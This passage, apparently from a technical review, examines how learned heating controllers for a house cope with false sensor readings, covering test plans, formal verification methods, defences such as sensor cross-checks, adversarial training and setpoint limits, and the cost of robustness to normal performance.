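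BOPTEST has the most relevant ready-made case for the example house: a building with a heat pump and water-based heating. *Disturbance-Adaptive Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2024) used this case alongside a commercial building and an office floor. BOPTEST supplies forecasts of weather, occupancy and internal heat separately from measurements, so a tester can forge a forecast without changing the real weather. It also calculates standard measures such as energy cost. In another BOPTEST case, which *Bayesian Optimization with Structured Measurements* (2026) used to tune a controller, a radiator responds slowly to its valve, so the case is useful for studying errors that build up over hours. However, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues note that BOPTEST's version for reinforcement learning doesn't let users change a building's weather, so that version is a poor choice for testing unfamiliar climates.

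CityLearn is better for groups of buildings, batteries and peaks in grid demand. It predicts heating and cooling needs with a neural network instead of simulating the building's physics in detail. If false readings in an attack test push the building into conditions that were rare in that network's training data, the simulator may be wrong along with the policy.

A simple building model is a reasonable place to search for failures, provided the tester repeats the worst ones in a detailed simulator. Controllers trained on simple models can work in real buildings. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a SAC policy that Silvestri and colleagues trained on a simplified thermal model with parameters fitted to measurements. In a real building, it improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller during a two-month cooling season, without using more energy.

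The recent robustness benchmarks do not test building controllers under attack. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) includes disturbances during and after training, and *RoAd-RL* combines attacks with defences in 192 configurations, but both use standard tasks such as robot control, driving or landing. *ARB4WM* concerns camera images. *Building2Building* has thousands of buildings. Its four types of task vary the goal, the building, the available equipment or the type of building, but none falsifies sensor readings. Adding the attacks from *RoAd-RL* to *Building2Building* would be an obvious next step, since both use the same standard interface between policy and simulator.

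### A test plan for the example house

The plan below uses a perturbation budget of 5%, which allows an error of 0.5 °C in the room reading. The clock stays fixed, and the room-reading error changes by at most 0.05 °C per step, except in the fault tests. The thermostat receives the same false readings as the policy.

| Test | Settings | Reason to reject the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | Ten recorded winters, including the coldest available | It costs more than the thermostat, or an occupied room falls below 18 °C |
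| Random errors | 1,000 winter days, with errors that last for hours | An occupied room falls below 19.5 °C |
| Sensor faults | Room reading 2 °C high, 2 °C low, drifting, stuck, or missing for six hours | An occupied room falls below 18 °C when the thermostat would have kept it warmer |
| Gradient attacks | 1 and 100 steps, on the network and on three copies | Electricity use rises by over 5% more than the thermostat's does |
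| Learned adversaries | At least 100, with different settings and two goals: a cold room and a high bill | Same limits for temperature and electricity |
| Falsification | The six numbers described above, 300 simulated days | Any negative score |

The limit of 19.5 °C follows from the comfort band. If the sensor reads at most 0.5 °C too high, a policy that keeps the reading at 20 °C or more also keeps the true temperature at 19.5 °C or more. An error of 2 °C would leave no margin above 18 °C. The 5% limit on electricity is a judgement, and an owner with many houses might choose a stricter one.

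A stuck sensor reading can also make the thermostat fail, so the house still needs a separate low-temperature device with its own sensor, no matter which policy passes the tests.

The tester should repeat the worst day from each test in BOPTEST's heat pump case, then rerun the whole test plan whenever the policy changes. Replaying only the old failures is not enough, because the new policy may fail in different states. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on one hopping robot, only 13% of the states that made one policy fail also did so for another policy trained with a different algorithm.

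## Can safe behaviour be proved?

Researchers can prove useful facts about a controller's individual decisions, but no study described here proves that a learned policy keeps a realistic building safe when the policy receives false readings.

A proof covers every case in a stated set, including those nobody has tested. Testing can't cover every case because the room temperature reading alone can take infinitely many values between 15 and 25 °C. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling methods such as falsification scale well enough for wide industrial use but can't give a formal guarantee.

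A proof depends on assumptions. For the example house, these would include its heat loss and heat capacity, the range of outdoor temperatures, the largest possible sensor error and the exact network that will run. If the real house loses more heat than the model, or the manufacturer retrains the network, the proof no longer applies. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) warns that the model used for design usually differs from the installed system.

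### One decision or many

Some guarantees about a single decision are very easy to make. In the Indiana trial, Mulayim and colleagues blocked any setpoint below 17 °C, for both MPC and reinforcement learning. This limit holds whatever the policy does, so nobody has to analyse the policy. But it applies only to the setpoint, so the room can still get colder than 17 °C. If the thermostat's sensor reads 1 °C too high, a setpoint of 17 °C lets the room cool to 16 °C.

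A guarantee about temperature has to cover how the building's temperature will change over time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit an obstacle but is already going too fast to stop. The example house is in a similar position during a cold spell of −25 °C, when the room may still be comfortable but even full power can't keep it above 20 °C for long.

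### A controller made of simple rules

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) made verification easier by using a decision tree as the controller. The tree checks one input at a time, such as whether the room is below 20 °C, until it reaches a leaf that contains a setpoint. Its six inputs are room temperature, outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, sunlight and number of occupants.

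The tree imitates a planner that uses a learned model of the building:

1. Train a neural network on the building's records to predict the next room temperature.
2. For one observation, try 1,000 random sequences of setpoints, each 20 steps long, and take the first setpoint of the sequence with the best predicted result.
3. Repeat this search and keep the most frequent answer. A single search is unreliable: in one test, the planner had a more than 10% chance of choosing 15 °C and a more than 10% chance of choosing 22 °C under the same conditions.
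4. Do the same for many observations, taken from the building's records with a little random noise added. This concentrates the effort on weather that the building actually gets.
5. Fit a decision tree to the resulting list of observations and setpoints.

The tree reached its best performance after about 100 observations and 28 minutes of computing. An and colleagues verified larger trees, with 599 leaves for Pittsburgh and 1,646 for Tucson.

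They set three criteria, using a winter comfort range of 20 to 23.5 °C:

- If the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the room temperature.
- If the room is comfortable, it must stay comfortable with at least a probability that the building manager chooses.

An and colleagues proved that their decision tree follows the rules for rooms that are too warm or too cold, but they only estimated the probability of staying comfortable. For the proofs, a program collects the conditions on the path to each leaf. These conditions define a range for each input, and the leaf returns the same setpoint for every observation within those ranges. The program can therefore check infinitely many observations with one comparison.

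No leaf broke the rule for warm rooms. In Tucson, 88 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program repaired them by changing the setpoint to the middle of the comfort range. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), an earlier study of verifiable decision trees, left automatic repair for future work.

As printed, the algorithm checks a leaf only if the whole box lies outside the comfort range, so it would skip a leaf for rooms between 19 and 21 °C. Splitting such boxes at 20 °C would solve this.

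The estimated probability of staying within the comfort range was 94.6% in Pittsburgh and 95.1% in Tucson. These figures give limited assurance because they cover only one 15-minute step and rely on the learned model's predictions. An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking any number, since every path that eventually fails contains a state just before the failure. But the one-step check counts all the earlier states on that path as safe. If each step independently had a 5% chance of leaving the comfort range, the chance of leaving it within 20 steps would be 64%.

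In a simulated five-zone building in January, the tree saved 149.6 kWh over the month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, compared with the building's default controller. An earlier learned method, CLUE, saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. An and colleagues report a 68.4% improvement in savings over CLUE, which is the average of the percentages for the two cities. With the two cities' savings added together, the tree saved 37% more than CLUE. They also report a 14.8% average improvement in comfort.

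The tree took 0.19 milliseconds to compute a setpoint, compared with 213 for the planner and 326 for CLUE. All three are fast enough for a decision every 15 minutes, so the difference matters mainly on cheap hardware.

### Checking and repairing one leaf

Suppose a leaf of the tree returns a setpoint of 19 °C whenever the room is below 20 °C and the outside temperature is above 8 °C. This works in a room at 18 °C. In a room at 19.5 °C, however, the setpoint is below the room temperature, so the heating stays off although the room is too cold. The leaf fails for every room from 19 °C up to 20 °C. Raising the setpoint to 20 °C fixes this, because the leaf is used only when the room is colder than that. An and colleagues' method would raise it to 21.75 °C.

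This proof assumes that the reading is true. An and colleagues do not consider false readings, so the extension below is my own reasoning.

If readings may be up to 1 °C too high, a room at 19.9 °C can produce a reading of 20.9 °C, which leads to a leaf meant for comfortable rooms. That leaf might return 18 °C to save energy. Requiring every leaf reachable at readings up to 21 °C to return at least 20 °C rules this out. This is stricter than necessary, since leaves that cover only much colder readings could safely return less. The program can check this requirement as easily as the original rule.

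The extended rule is enough only if the thermostat that applies the setpoint has its own accurate sensor. If the thermostat uses the same false reading, it compares a setpoint of 20 °C with a reading of 20.9 °C and keeps the heating off. The leaves would then have to return at least 21 °C. With correct readings and an outdoor temperature of 0 °C, holding the example house at 21 °C instead of 20 °C takes 5% more heat.

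The two proved rules are also easy to satisfy. A tree that returned 21.75 °C in every leaf would satisfy both, even with a completely false reading, but it would be no better than a thermostat with a fixed setting. Proving the rules excludes one kind of bad decision but doesn't show that the room stays comfortable.

### Putting bounds on a neural network

Verification methods can calculate limits on a neural network's output for a whole range of inputs, even though the network, unlike a decision tree, has no leaves to check one by one. The simplest method, interval bounds, works through the network layer by layer and calculates a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value.

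Consider a tiny network with two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, that sets the heat pump's output u as a share of full power:

h₁ = max(0, 22 − T)

h₂ = max(0, 21 − T)

u = h₁ − h₂

The controller runs the pump at full power below 21 °C and reduces the output steadily to zero at 22 °C. If T is between 20 and 20.5 °C, then h₁ is between 1.5 and 2 and h₂ is between 0.5 and 1. The interval bounds for u are therefore 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the pump's limit reduces the upper bound to 1.

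The true output is exactly 1 over the whole range. The bounds are correct but loose, because the lower bound combines the value of h₁ at 20.5 °C with the value of h₂ at 20 °C, and the room can't have both temperatures at once.

Splitting the range in half and checking each half separately raises the lower bound to 0.75. This takes much more computation when there are many inputs, because halving the range of each of 31 inputs produces over two billion combinations to check. More precise tools use formulas in T instead of plain numbers, so T cancels out in this example.

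### Why the bounds loosen over time

Reachability analysis starts with a range of temperatures, bounds the controller's action, calculates the range of temperatures that could follow, and repeats the process from that new range for each time step. If no range includes an unsafe temperature, the controller is safe for the time steps analysed.

When it is 0 °C outside, the temperature of the example house after 15 minutes is about 0.995 · T + 0.2 · u. The table compares the true range with the range from interval bounds.

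| Time | True range (°C) | Calculated range (°C) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20.00 to 20.50 | 20.00 to 20.50 |
| 15 minutes | 20.10 to 20.60 | 20.00 to 20.60 |
| 30 minutes | 20.20 to 20.69 | 19.98 to 20.69 |
| 1 hour | 20.40 to 20.89 | 19.87 to 20.89 |

The house warms up from every starting temperature, but after 30 minutes the analysis can no longer rule out a room temperature below 20 °C. A wider range of possible temperatures loosens the bounds on the pump's output, which widens the next temperature range. After an hour, the bounds allow anything from no heat to full power.

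Errors build up in the calculations of verification tools, so a failed proof does not mean that the controller is unsafe. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of a verified drug-delivery system, attributes the tools' limited time horizons to this build-up.

One remedy is to check all the steps as a single problem, but that problem contains a copy of the network for every step. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) therefore describes the step-by-step method as often more tractable, even though it gives wider ranges. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) keeps interval analysis fast by combining bounds on the network with the equations of the system it controls.

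Decision trees are also hard to prove safe over many steps. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) verified trees that balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem called cart-pole. None of the trees with a near-maximal reward was proved safe for all 200 steps, and one was proved safe for only 27. For a heating controller that acts every 15 minutes, 27 steps would cover less than seven hours.

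König and colleagues then retrained their trees from situations that led to possible failures, which raised the average proven length from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7. Kresse and colleagues, like An and colleagues, edit the controller directly instead of retraining it. But they search backwards from the failure, because the decision that caused it may have come many steps earlier.

### A range that the house never leaves

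Another way to avoid the build-up of errors is to find an invariant set, a set of states that the system can never leave. A proof then only has to cover one step from each state in the set, and the result holds for any number of steps.

Suppose the tiny network controls the example house, the outdoor temperature stays between −20 and 20 °C, and there is no heat from sunlight or people. An attacker can shift the room reading by up to 0.5 °C in either direction at every step. When the room is at 20 °C, the reading is at most 20.5 °C, so the pump runs at full power, which is enough to hold 20 °C even at −20 °C outside. When the room is at 22.5 °C, the reading is at least 22 °C, so the pump is off and the room cools. From any temperature in between, a single step can't take the room past either limit. A room that starts between 20 and 22.5 °C therefore stays in that range indefinitely, whatever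 false readings the attacker chooses.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) automates this kind of argument for neural networks. Its algorithm assumes a limit on how far the readings can move from normal and bounds the network's actions for all readings within that limit. It then calculates the most extreme readings that those actions and the attack could produce. If these are within the assumed limit, the readings can never exceed it. If not, the algorithm raises the limit and tries again, and gives up if the system could exceed its safety limits.

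One certification method was tested on a cart-pole controller, with an attacker falsifying the measured angle of the pole. With a safety limit of 0.7 degrees, the method certified the controller against errors of up to about 0.074 degrees at every step, for unlimited time. This was 5.3 times the largest error that could be certified by an older method, which describes the whole network by one worst-case slope. The result applies to a simplified linear model of the cart and pole.

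Random errors again did much less harm than planned ones. Random errors of up to 0.07 degrees tilted the pole by at most 0.073 degrees over a million steps. Planned errors of the same size tilted it by 0.44 degrees because their timing matched the controlled pole's natural rhythm.

A heating controller should in one respect be easier to certify than a controller that balances a pole, because an uncontrolled pole falls over while an unheated house only drifts towards the outdoor temperature. But many heating policies also use weather and price forecasts, and a proof would have to cover every permitted combination of those inputs.

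### Have the tools reached buildings?

The annual ARCH-COMP competition gives a good picture of what current tools can do. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools handled 12 problems involving vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft, pendulums and similar machines, but no buildings. The networks had at most 12 inputs and a thousand neurons, while the battery controller in CityLearn had 31 inputs. The problems were the same as in 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones as they had then, although one tool became much faster.

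In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated range of positions grew extremely fast and no tool solved the full problem. Verification time also depended heavily on training. In a robot navigation problem, one tool needed 412 seconds to verify an ordinary network but 2.3 seconds to verify a network whose training had allowed for uncertain states.

Some researchers therefore design controllers to be easier to verify. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, cut each hidden layer of a docking controller from 256 neurons to 20 and started the spacecraft within 5 metres of its target instead of 150. They then proved that it would eventually dock. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, trained controllers to be provably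 safe over gradually longer periods. On driving and drone tasks, their proofs covered up to ten times as many time steps as those from earlier methods, but they assumed that a known neural network describes the controlled system exactly.

Safe behaviour can be proved for simplified building models. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) constructs a barrier certificate for an example network of rooms. The certificate is a function that defines a boundary between the permitted starting temperatures and the unsafe ones, which the room temperatures cannot cross. The calculation took about 0.05 seconds.

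Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) made the closest attempt at a proof for a realistic building, in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*. They used EnergyPlus to simulate eight air-conditioned zones in Morocco and trained a PPO policy with 84 inputs to keep the zones between 20 and 26 °C. They report that the policy is certified safe with a margin of 2.003 °C.

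Ziadi and colleagues start from recorded simulation steps. If every possible state is close to a recorded one, and there are known limits on how strongly the building and the policy respond to small differences, the next temperatures can't differ much from the recorded ones. They calculate a maximum difference of 0.997 °C. Subtracting this from 3 °C, half the width of the comfort range, leaves a margin of 2.003 °C.

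This is not a proof, for three reasons. The limits on the building's response are the largest values found in simulated data, so the true limits may be higher. The study also measures how close the recorded states are to each other, which does not show that every possible state is close to a recorded one. Finally, the theorem requires all recorded temperatures to lie between about 21 and 25 °C, but the reported check confirms only that they were between 20 and 26 °C.

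The certificate also applies to a policy that Ziadi and colleagues retrained with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, not to the SAC policy that cut energy use by 27.6%. It assumes that the readings are true. By the study's formula, a false observation that differs from the true one by 0.018 on the network's scaled inputs could use up the whole margin.

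## What makes a learned controller more robust, and at what cost?

A defence can check the readings before the policy receives them, change how the policy trains, or limit what its commands can do. For an ordinary house, a second temperature sensor and firm limits on the heat pump probably protect more than changing the training does, and they reduce performance less on the many days without an attack.

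### Checking the readings

The simplest defence is to reject readings that can't be true. The example house warms or cools by only about 0.1 °C in 15 minutes, so a controller could ignore any reading that moves by more than 0.2 °C in one step. An attacker can get around this by increasing the error by 0.05 °C per step, which adds up to 2 °C in ten hours. The rule also rejects true readings when somebody opens a window in winter, so the programmer has to decide how long the controller should wait before it accepts a new value.

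A stuck sensor passes that test because its reading never moves, but a simple heat balance can expose it. For example, after three hours at full power with 0 °C outside, the room should be about 1 °C warmer, so a reading that hasn't changed is almost certainly wrong. Constant errors are harder to find this way. If the sensor reads 1 °C too high and the room is 1 °C too cold as a result, the house needs only 0.2 kW less heat than expected, which a little sunshine could also explain.

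Comparing sensors works better against constant errors. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier controller that replaced sudden spikes with the reading from the nearest zone. If two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong, but with three sensors the controller can use the middle value. If two accurate sensors read 20.9 and 21.1 °C, the middle value stays between those numbers whatever the third sensor reports. This fails if an intruder controls an online service that carries all three readings.

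### A second estimate of the temperature

Xu and colleagues built a learned version of such a check for cooling. One neural network estimates the current room temperature from the previous 20 minutes of readings, outdoor temperatures and airflow commands. A second network compares this estimate with the sensor's reading and selects whichever seems closer to the true temperature. A DQN then uses the selected value to set the airflow every 15 minutes.

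In the published version of the study, Xu and colleagues explain that they kept the raw reading as an option because the estimate can be poor when training data are scarce. They also explain that they put only a few faults in the training data because too many made the estimator harder to train.

They tested the system in EnergyPlus on a one-zone building and a four-zone building, using August weather from Riverside, California. In one fault pattern, each one-minute reading had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random number between 10 and 40 °C. In the other, a fault had a 10% chance of starting each minute and lasted up to five minutes. The table gives averages over the four zones, for a comfort range of 19 to 24 °C.

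| Faults | Time outside range, plain DQN | Time outside range, with selection | Energy cost, plain DQN | Energy cost, with selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.7% | 0.8% | 258 | 259 |
| Random, 40% of readings | 22.2% | 0.8% | 221 | 302 |
| Random, 80% of readings | 48.1% | 1.2% | 188 | 321 |
| Lasting five minutes | 29.3% | 8.8% | 211 | 261 |

The selection step has almost no downside when the sensors work. With 80% of readings false, it kept the rooms comfortable but raised the energy cost by 24% over normal operation. The plain DQN's energy cost fell by 27%, presumably because it often failed to cool the rooms.

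The last row is the most relevant to a real attack. Roughly 40% of the readings were false in that test, about the same as in the second row, yet the rooms were outside the comfort range ten times as often. The only difference was that the faults came in runs of five minutes.

Faults in buildings can last for months, and Xu and colleagues did not test any that long. Their estimator uses the history of the same sensor, so a constant error of 1 °C would probably shift both the estimate and the reading, and the selector would have to choose between two similar wrong values. The random values were also easy to recognise, since they differed from a room at 22 °C by almost 8 °C on average. The results are good evidence that this method handles brief, large errors, but they show little about how it handles small, lasting ones.

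The method also needs clean data at the start. The researchers trained the estimator on eight days of operation under a simple on/off controller and assumed that no fault or attack had affected those days. Adding a rough physical model of the building cut the data needed for a given accuracy to about a quarter, which shortens the period over which that assumption must hold.

### Training against an adversary

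The defences above leave the policy itself unchanged. Adversarial training instead exposes it to false readings until it learns to cope with them. In the alternating method of *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, two neural networks take turns:

1. Freeze the policy. Train the adversary to alter the observations, within the perturbation budget, so that the policy earns as little reward as possible.
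2. Freeze the adversary. Train the policy on the altered observations.
3. Repeat both steps until neither network improves much.

In the example house, the adversary might learn to add 0.5 °C to the afternoon readings so that the house is too cold when electricity becomes expensive in the evening. The policy might respond by starting the heat pump earlier or relying more on the clock. The battery policy trained this way in CityLearn relied more on the clock, and it bought more electricity than the ordinary policy when there was no attack.

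Alternating training is slow because the adversary needs simulated experience too. According to Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, this effectively doubles the experience required. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that two versions of alternating training took 2.1 and 3.9 times as long as ordinary PPO on a simulated running robot.

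*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) warns that the policy may also learn to beat only the adversary it trained with. Andam and colleagues tested a running robot trained in alternation with an adversary, and it scored 5,401 normally but only 343 against the strongest of 2,328 new adversaries. Using the same method on that robot, Nakanishi and colleagues reported 5,082 normally and 3,504 at worst. They had trained it for five times as long and added a penalty on sharp responses, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

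Nakanishi and colleagues also developed a method that needs no separate adversary. It uses the policy's estimates of long-run reward to find the worst false observation, then trains the policy on it. On the running robot, the method needed one-sixth as much simulated experience as a comparable alternating method, and its worst score was 4,647, compared with 1,823 for the alternating method.

Training with random errors takes less computation than training against an adversary, but it probably produces a less robust controller. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* found that wind farm controllers trained alongside adversaries were more robust than those trained with randomly generated noise.

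### Penalising sharp responses

Another approach adds a penalty to the training objective:

loss = usual loss + κ · (largest change in the action that a permitted false reading can cause)

The constant κ sets how much the training favours a steady response over normal reward. The method needs no extra simulated experience, but in Andam and colleagues' timings it took 1.9 times as long as ordinary PPO because it calculates the largest change at every update. The penalty covers one step at a time, so it doesn't directly address attacks that build up over hours. In the worst case, the running robot kept 77% of its normal score and a walking robot kept 7%.

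Penalizing a controller's response to the room sensor would do little to protect a house from sensor errors, because a constant error shifts the room temperature by nearly the same amount however steeply the controller responds. A gentler controller also lets the room temperature change more when the weather changes. For example, one controller might lower the heat pump's output from full power to zero as the room warms from 21 to 22 °C, and a gentler one might do so from 19 to 23 °C. When the outdoor temperature drops from 0 to −10 °C, the room ends up 0.2 °C cooler under the first controller and 0.9 °C cooler under the gentler one.

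The penalty makes more sense for inputs that should have only a small effect, such as the temperature forecast for a single hour. If training gave that forecast too much weight, reducing its influence would improve both robustness and normal performance. A designer could apply the penalty to the forecasts but not to the room sensor.

### A voltage controller that improved

The most encouraging recent result comes from electricity networks. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a variant of DQN to keep voltages within 5% of nominal on a standard 123-node test network with 20 solar installations. The policy sets inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries once an hour.

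The researchers trained the policy normally for the first 1,000 of 9,000 simulated days, because strong attacks at the start can make training unstable. After that, they altered the voltage readings half the time, using either a single-step attack or 20-step projected gradient descent. They then tested each policy for 50 days without an attack and under both attacks.

| Training | Reward, no attack | Reward, single-step attack | Reward, 20-step attack | Voltage violations, 20-step attack |
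| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 5,437 |
| Against single-step attacks | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 257 |
| Against 20-step attacks | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 |

Both adversarially trained policies did better than the ordinary one even without an attack. Chung and Zhang suggest that the false readings made the policy explore a wider range of situations. The ordinary policy also learned more slowly, so longer training or better settings might have narrowed the gap. The study gives no error ranges for these scores, so a 5% difference in reward without an attack could be luck.

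The protection against attack is much too large to be due to chance. However, the test attacks had the same budget as the training attacks, and neither kind accounts for later time steps, so a learned adversary would be a harder test.

### Training with missing inputs

Learned controllers also have to cope with missing data, as the Indiana trial showed. A common remedy is to hide inputs at random during training. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, instead hid the inputs whose loss would most reduce the policy's performance.

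One training method hides one input for a whole simulated run, replaces it with zero, and sets a separate flag to mark it as missing. Every 5,000 steps, it measures how well the policy performs without each input, then more often hides the inputs whose absence hurts performance most. On three simulated robots, its policies did better than policies trained with randomly hidden inputs when the most important input was missing. The advantage was greatest for the robot with 105 inputs, where the policy trained with randomly hidden inputs failed almost completely in its worst case.

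The same problem could easily arise in heating. The controller that Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues trained has 19 inputs, and only one is the room temperature. If training hid one input at random in each run, it would hide the room temperature in only about 5% of runs. The controller's average score across all missing inputs could be good even if it let the house go cold whenever the room sensor failed.

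This training helps only when the controller can detect that a reading is missing. A stuck sensor keeps sending plausible numbers, so nothing flags its readings as missing.

### Limits on the commands

Limiting a controller's output works regardless of why the policy made a bad decision. Suppose the controller can only send setpoints between 20 and 22 °C to a thermostat with an accurate sensor. When it is 0 °C outside, holding 22 °C takes 10% more heat than holding 20 °C, so even an attacker with complete control of the policy can't waste more heat than that for long. The attacker could still shift heating to hours when electricity is expensive. A narrower range would reduce the waste further, but the house could then store less heat when electricity is cheap.

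Limits can also prevent specific mistakes. Mulayim and colleagues raised setpoints in steps to avoid starting the expensive backup heating.

Limiting the battery policy in CityLearn to coarse action levels made it less vulnerable to adversarial inputs but did not reduce abrupt swings in demand. With a thermostat that accepts only whole degrees, a small input error would usually leave the setpoint unchanged, but an error that did change it would shift heat use by about 5%.

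Smoothing limits how fast the output can change. If the heat pump's output can change by at most a tenth of full power every 15 minutes, an attack that reverses direction at every step has almost no effect. An attack that keeps pushing in one direction can still take the pump from full power to zero in two and a half hours. Smoothing therefore protects the compressor better than it protects the room's temperature, and it delays the response to a real drop in temperature.

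In *Robust Sequence Policy Distillation with Dataset Aggregation for Deployable Multi-Objective HVAC Control*, Nkashama, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to imitate a learned office controller, with a penalty on rapid changes in that network's actions. The second network uses the previous two hours of data instead of a single observation.

This design performed poorly on comfort. In simulated weather from Edmonton, Canada, the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants exceeded the usual 10% limit in 72% of time steps, and even in mild San Francisco it did so in 45%. The original controller also broke comfort limits, so smoothing may not be the cause. The study reports neither how smooth the actions became nor any tests under attack.

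### A fallback needs its own sensor

A fallback controller is a simple device, such as a thermostat, that takes over when the learned policy fails. Chung and Zhang describe an earlier scheme of this kind for power networks. It normally calculates all settings centrally but switches to local settings when an attacker has compromised the central calculation.

It is hard to know when to switch from the learned policy to the fallback. If both use the same sensor, a false reading that makes the policy underheat the house also delays the switch, and a sensor stuck at 21 °C prevents it. Even if the switch happened, a thermostat would receive the same 21 °C reading and leave the heat off. It would only remove any extra harm the policy caused by overreacting.

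A fallback controller with its own sensor and its own link to the heat pump starts the heat on time unless the attacker also alters that sensor's reading. A learned shield, like the one Xiong and colleagues built for robots, needs a separate sensor as much as a thermostat does. The fallback should also be simple enough for an engineer to check, which favours a thermostat or a small verified decision tree over another neural network.

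Attackers may trigger a fallback on purpose, for example by sending readings that fail the checks. The example house would then lose its savings from cheap electricity, about 80 cents on the evening described at the start, but it would stay warm. That is a good trade if it happens rarely. If harmless data gaps trigger the fallback every few days, the lost savings may mean the learned controller wasn't worth buying.

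### Does robustness reduce normal performance?

Researchers disagree about whether a policy must give up some normal reward to resist attacks. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to. They also proved how rarely a small perturbation changes the optimal action in complex tasks.

Their proof assumes a finite set of actions and an adversary that can only show the policy false observations with the same best action as the true one. An exactly optimal policy then takes the right action whatever the adversary does, so it earns the same reward with and without the attack, and no other policy can earn more. As evidence, the researchers trained a DQN to reduce its largest errors instead of its average error. On four Atari games, it scored nearly the same with and without a ten-step attack.

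Five of the same researchers also wrote one of the strongest papers on the other side, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025). They accept that the best policy can be robust but find that training usually fails to reach it. On four simulated robots, training against the strongest adversary reduced the normal score by 32 to 72%. The researchers explain that a very strong adversary creates many mediocre policies that no small change can improve, and training gets stuck at one of them. They got better results by adjusting the adversary's strength during training than by always using the strongest one.

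These papers therefore differ more on what current training achieves than on what is possible. The table compares normal and worst-case scores from three studies. The two robot studies use the same hopping and running robots but different training algorithms.

| Study and task | Normal, ordinary training | Normal, robust training | Worst case, ordinary training | Worst case, robust training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
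| Li, Lv and colleagues, hopping robot | 3,081 | 2,101 | 79 | 1,001 |
| Li, Lv and colleagues, running robot | 5,048 | 1,412 | −213 | 1,079 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, hopping robot | 3,199 | 3,297 | 2,979 | 3,212 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, running robot | 10,985 | 6,027 | −51 | 4,647 |
| Chung and Zhang, voltage control | −7.11 | −6.73 | −23.34 | −9.16 |

Making a controller more robust doesn't always worsen its normal performance, but nobody can assume in advance that it won't. Nakanishi and colleagues' hopping robot lost no performance in normal use, but its ordinary policy was already robust, so there was little to fix. Their running robot lost 45% of its normal score. *ARMOR* (2025) reports another case without a loss, for drones under physical attack. Its policy first trains with information about the attacks and then learns to manage without it, and it matched an ordinary policy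 when there was no attack.

### Do the conditions hold in a building?

The central assumption of the "no cost" proof is doubtful for heating, because states in which a small error changes the best action may be common in a house. When there is no reason to store heat, the cheapest way to satisfy a minimum of 20 °C is to keep the room just above it, where such errors matter. If the room is at 19.9 °C, the pump should run, but a controller given a false reading of 20.4 °C could leave it off.

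A controller with an unreliable sensor needs a safety margin. If the reading may be 0.5 °C too high, the controller has to aim for 20.5 °C to be sure of 20 °C. With 0 °C outside, this takes 2.5% more heat, or about 120 kWh of electricity over a 150-day season, which costs $12 at 10 cents per kWh. No training method can avoid this extra heating if the comfort limit is strict and the policy has no other way to estimate the temperature. A sensor with an error of at most 0.1 °C would reduce the extra heat to 0.5%.

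The assumption that small input errors shouldn't change the controller's action is more reasonable for other inputs, such as the price on a tariff with only two widely separated levels. A slightly wrong forecast for tomorrow afternoon usually shouldn't change what the heat pump does tonight either. If a policy responds strongly to such errors, better training could make it more robust without any loss of performance.

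The proof assumes a finite set of actions, which is true for on/off heat pumps and for policies that choose from a few power levels. It does not apply to policies that can choose any level, because even a tiny change in temperature then slightly changes the best output, though the resulting loss may be very small.

### A house, a hospital and ten thousand houses

In a single house, the most likely source of a false reading is a bad sensor, and the most likely attacker is somebody who can reach the thermostat. If adversarial training raised normal electricity use by 5%, the owner of the example house would pay about $25 more a season for protection against an attack that may never happen. A separate low-temperature thermostat, a setpoint range and a minimum rest between compressor starts would prevent more serious harm, and they need not raise normal electricity use much. If a manufacturer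 can show that its robust policy costs nothing extra, the owner should prefer it.

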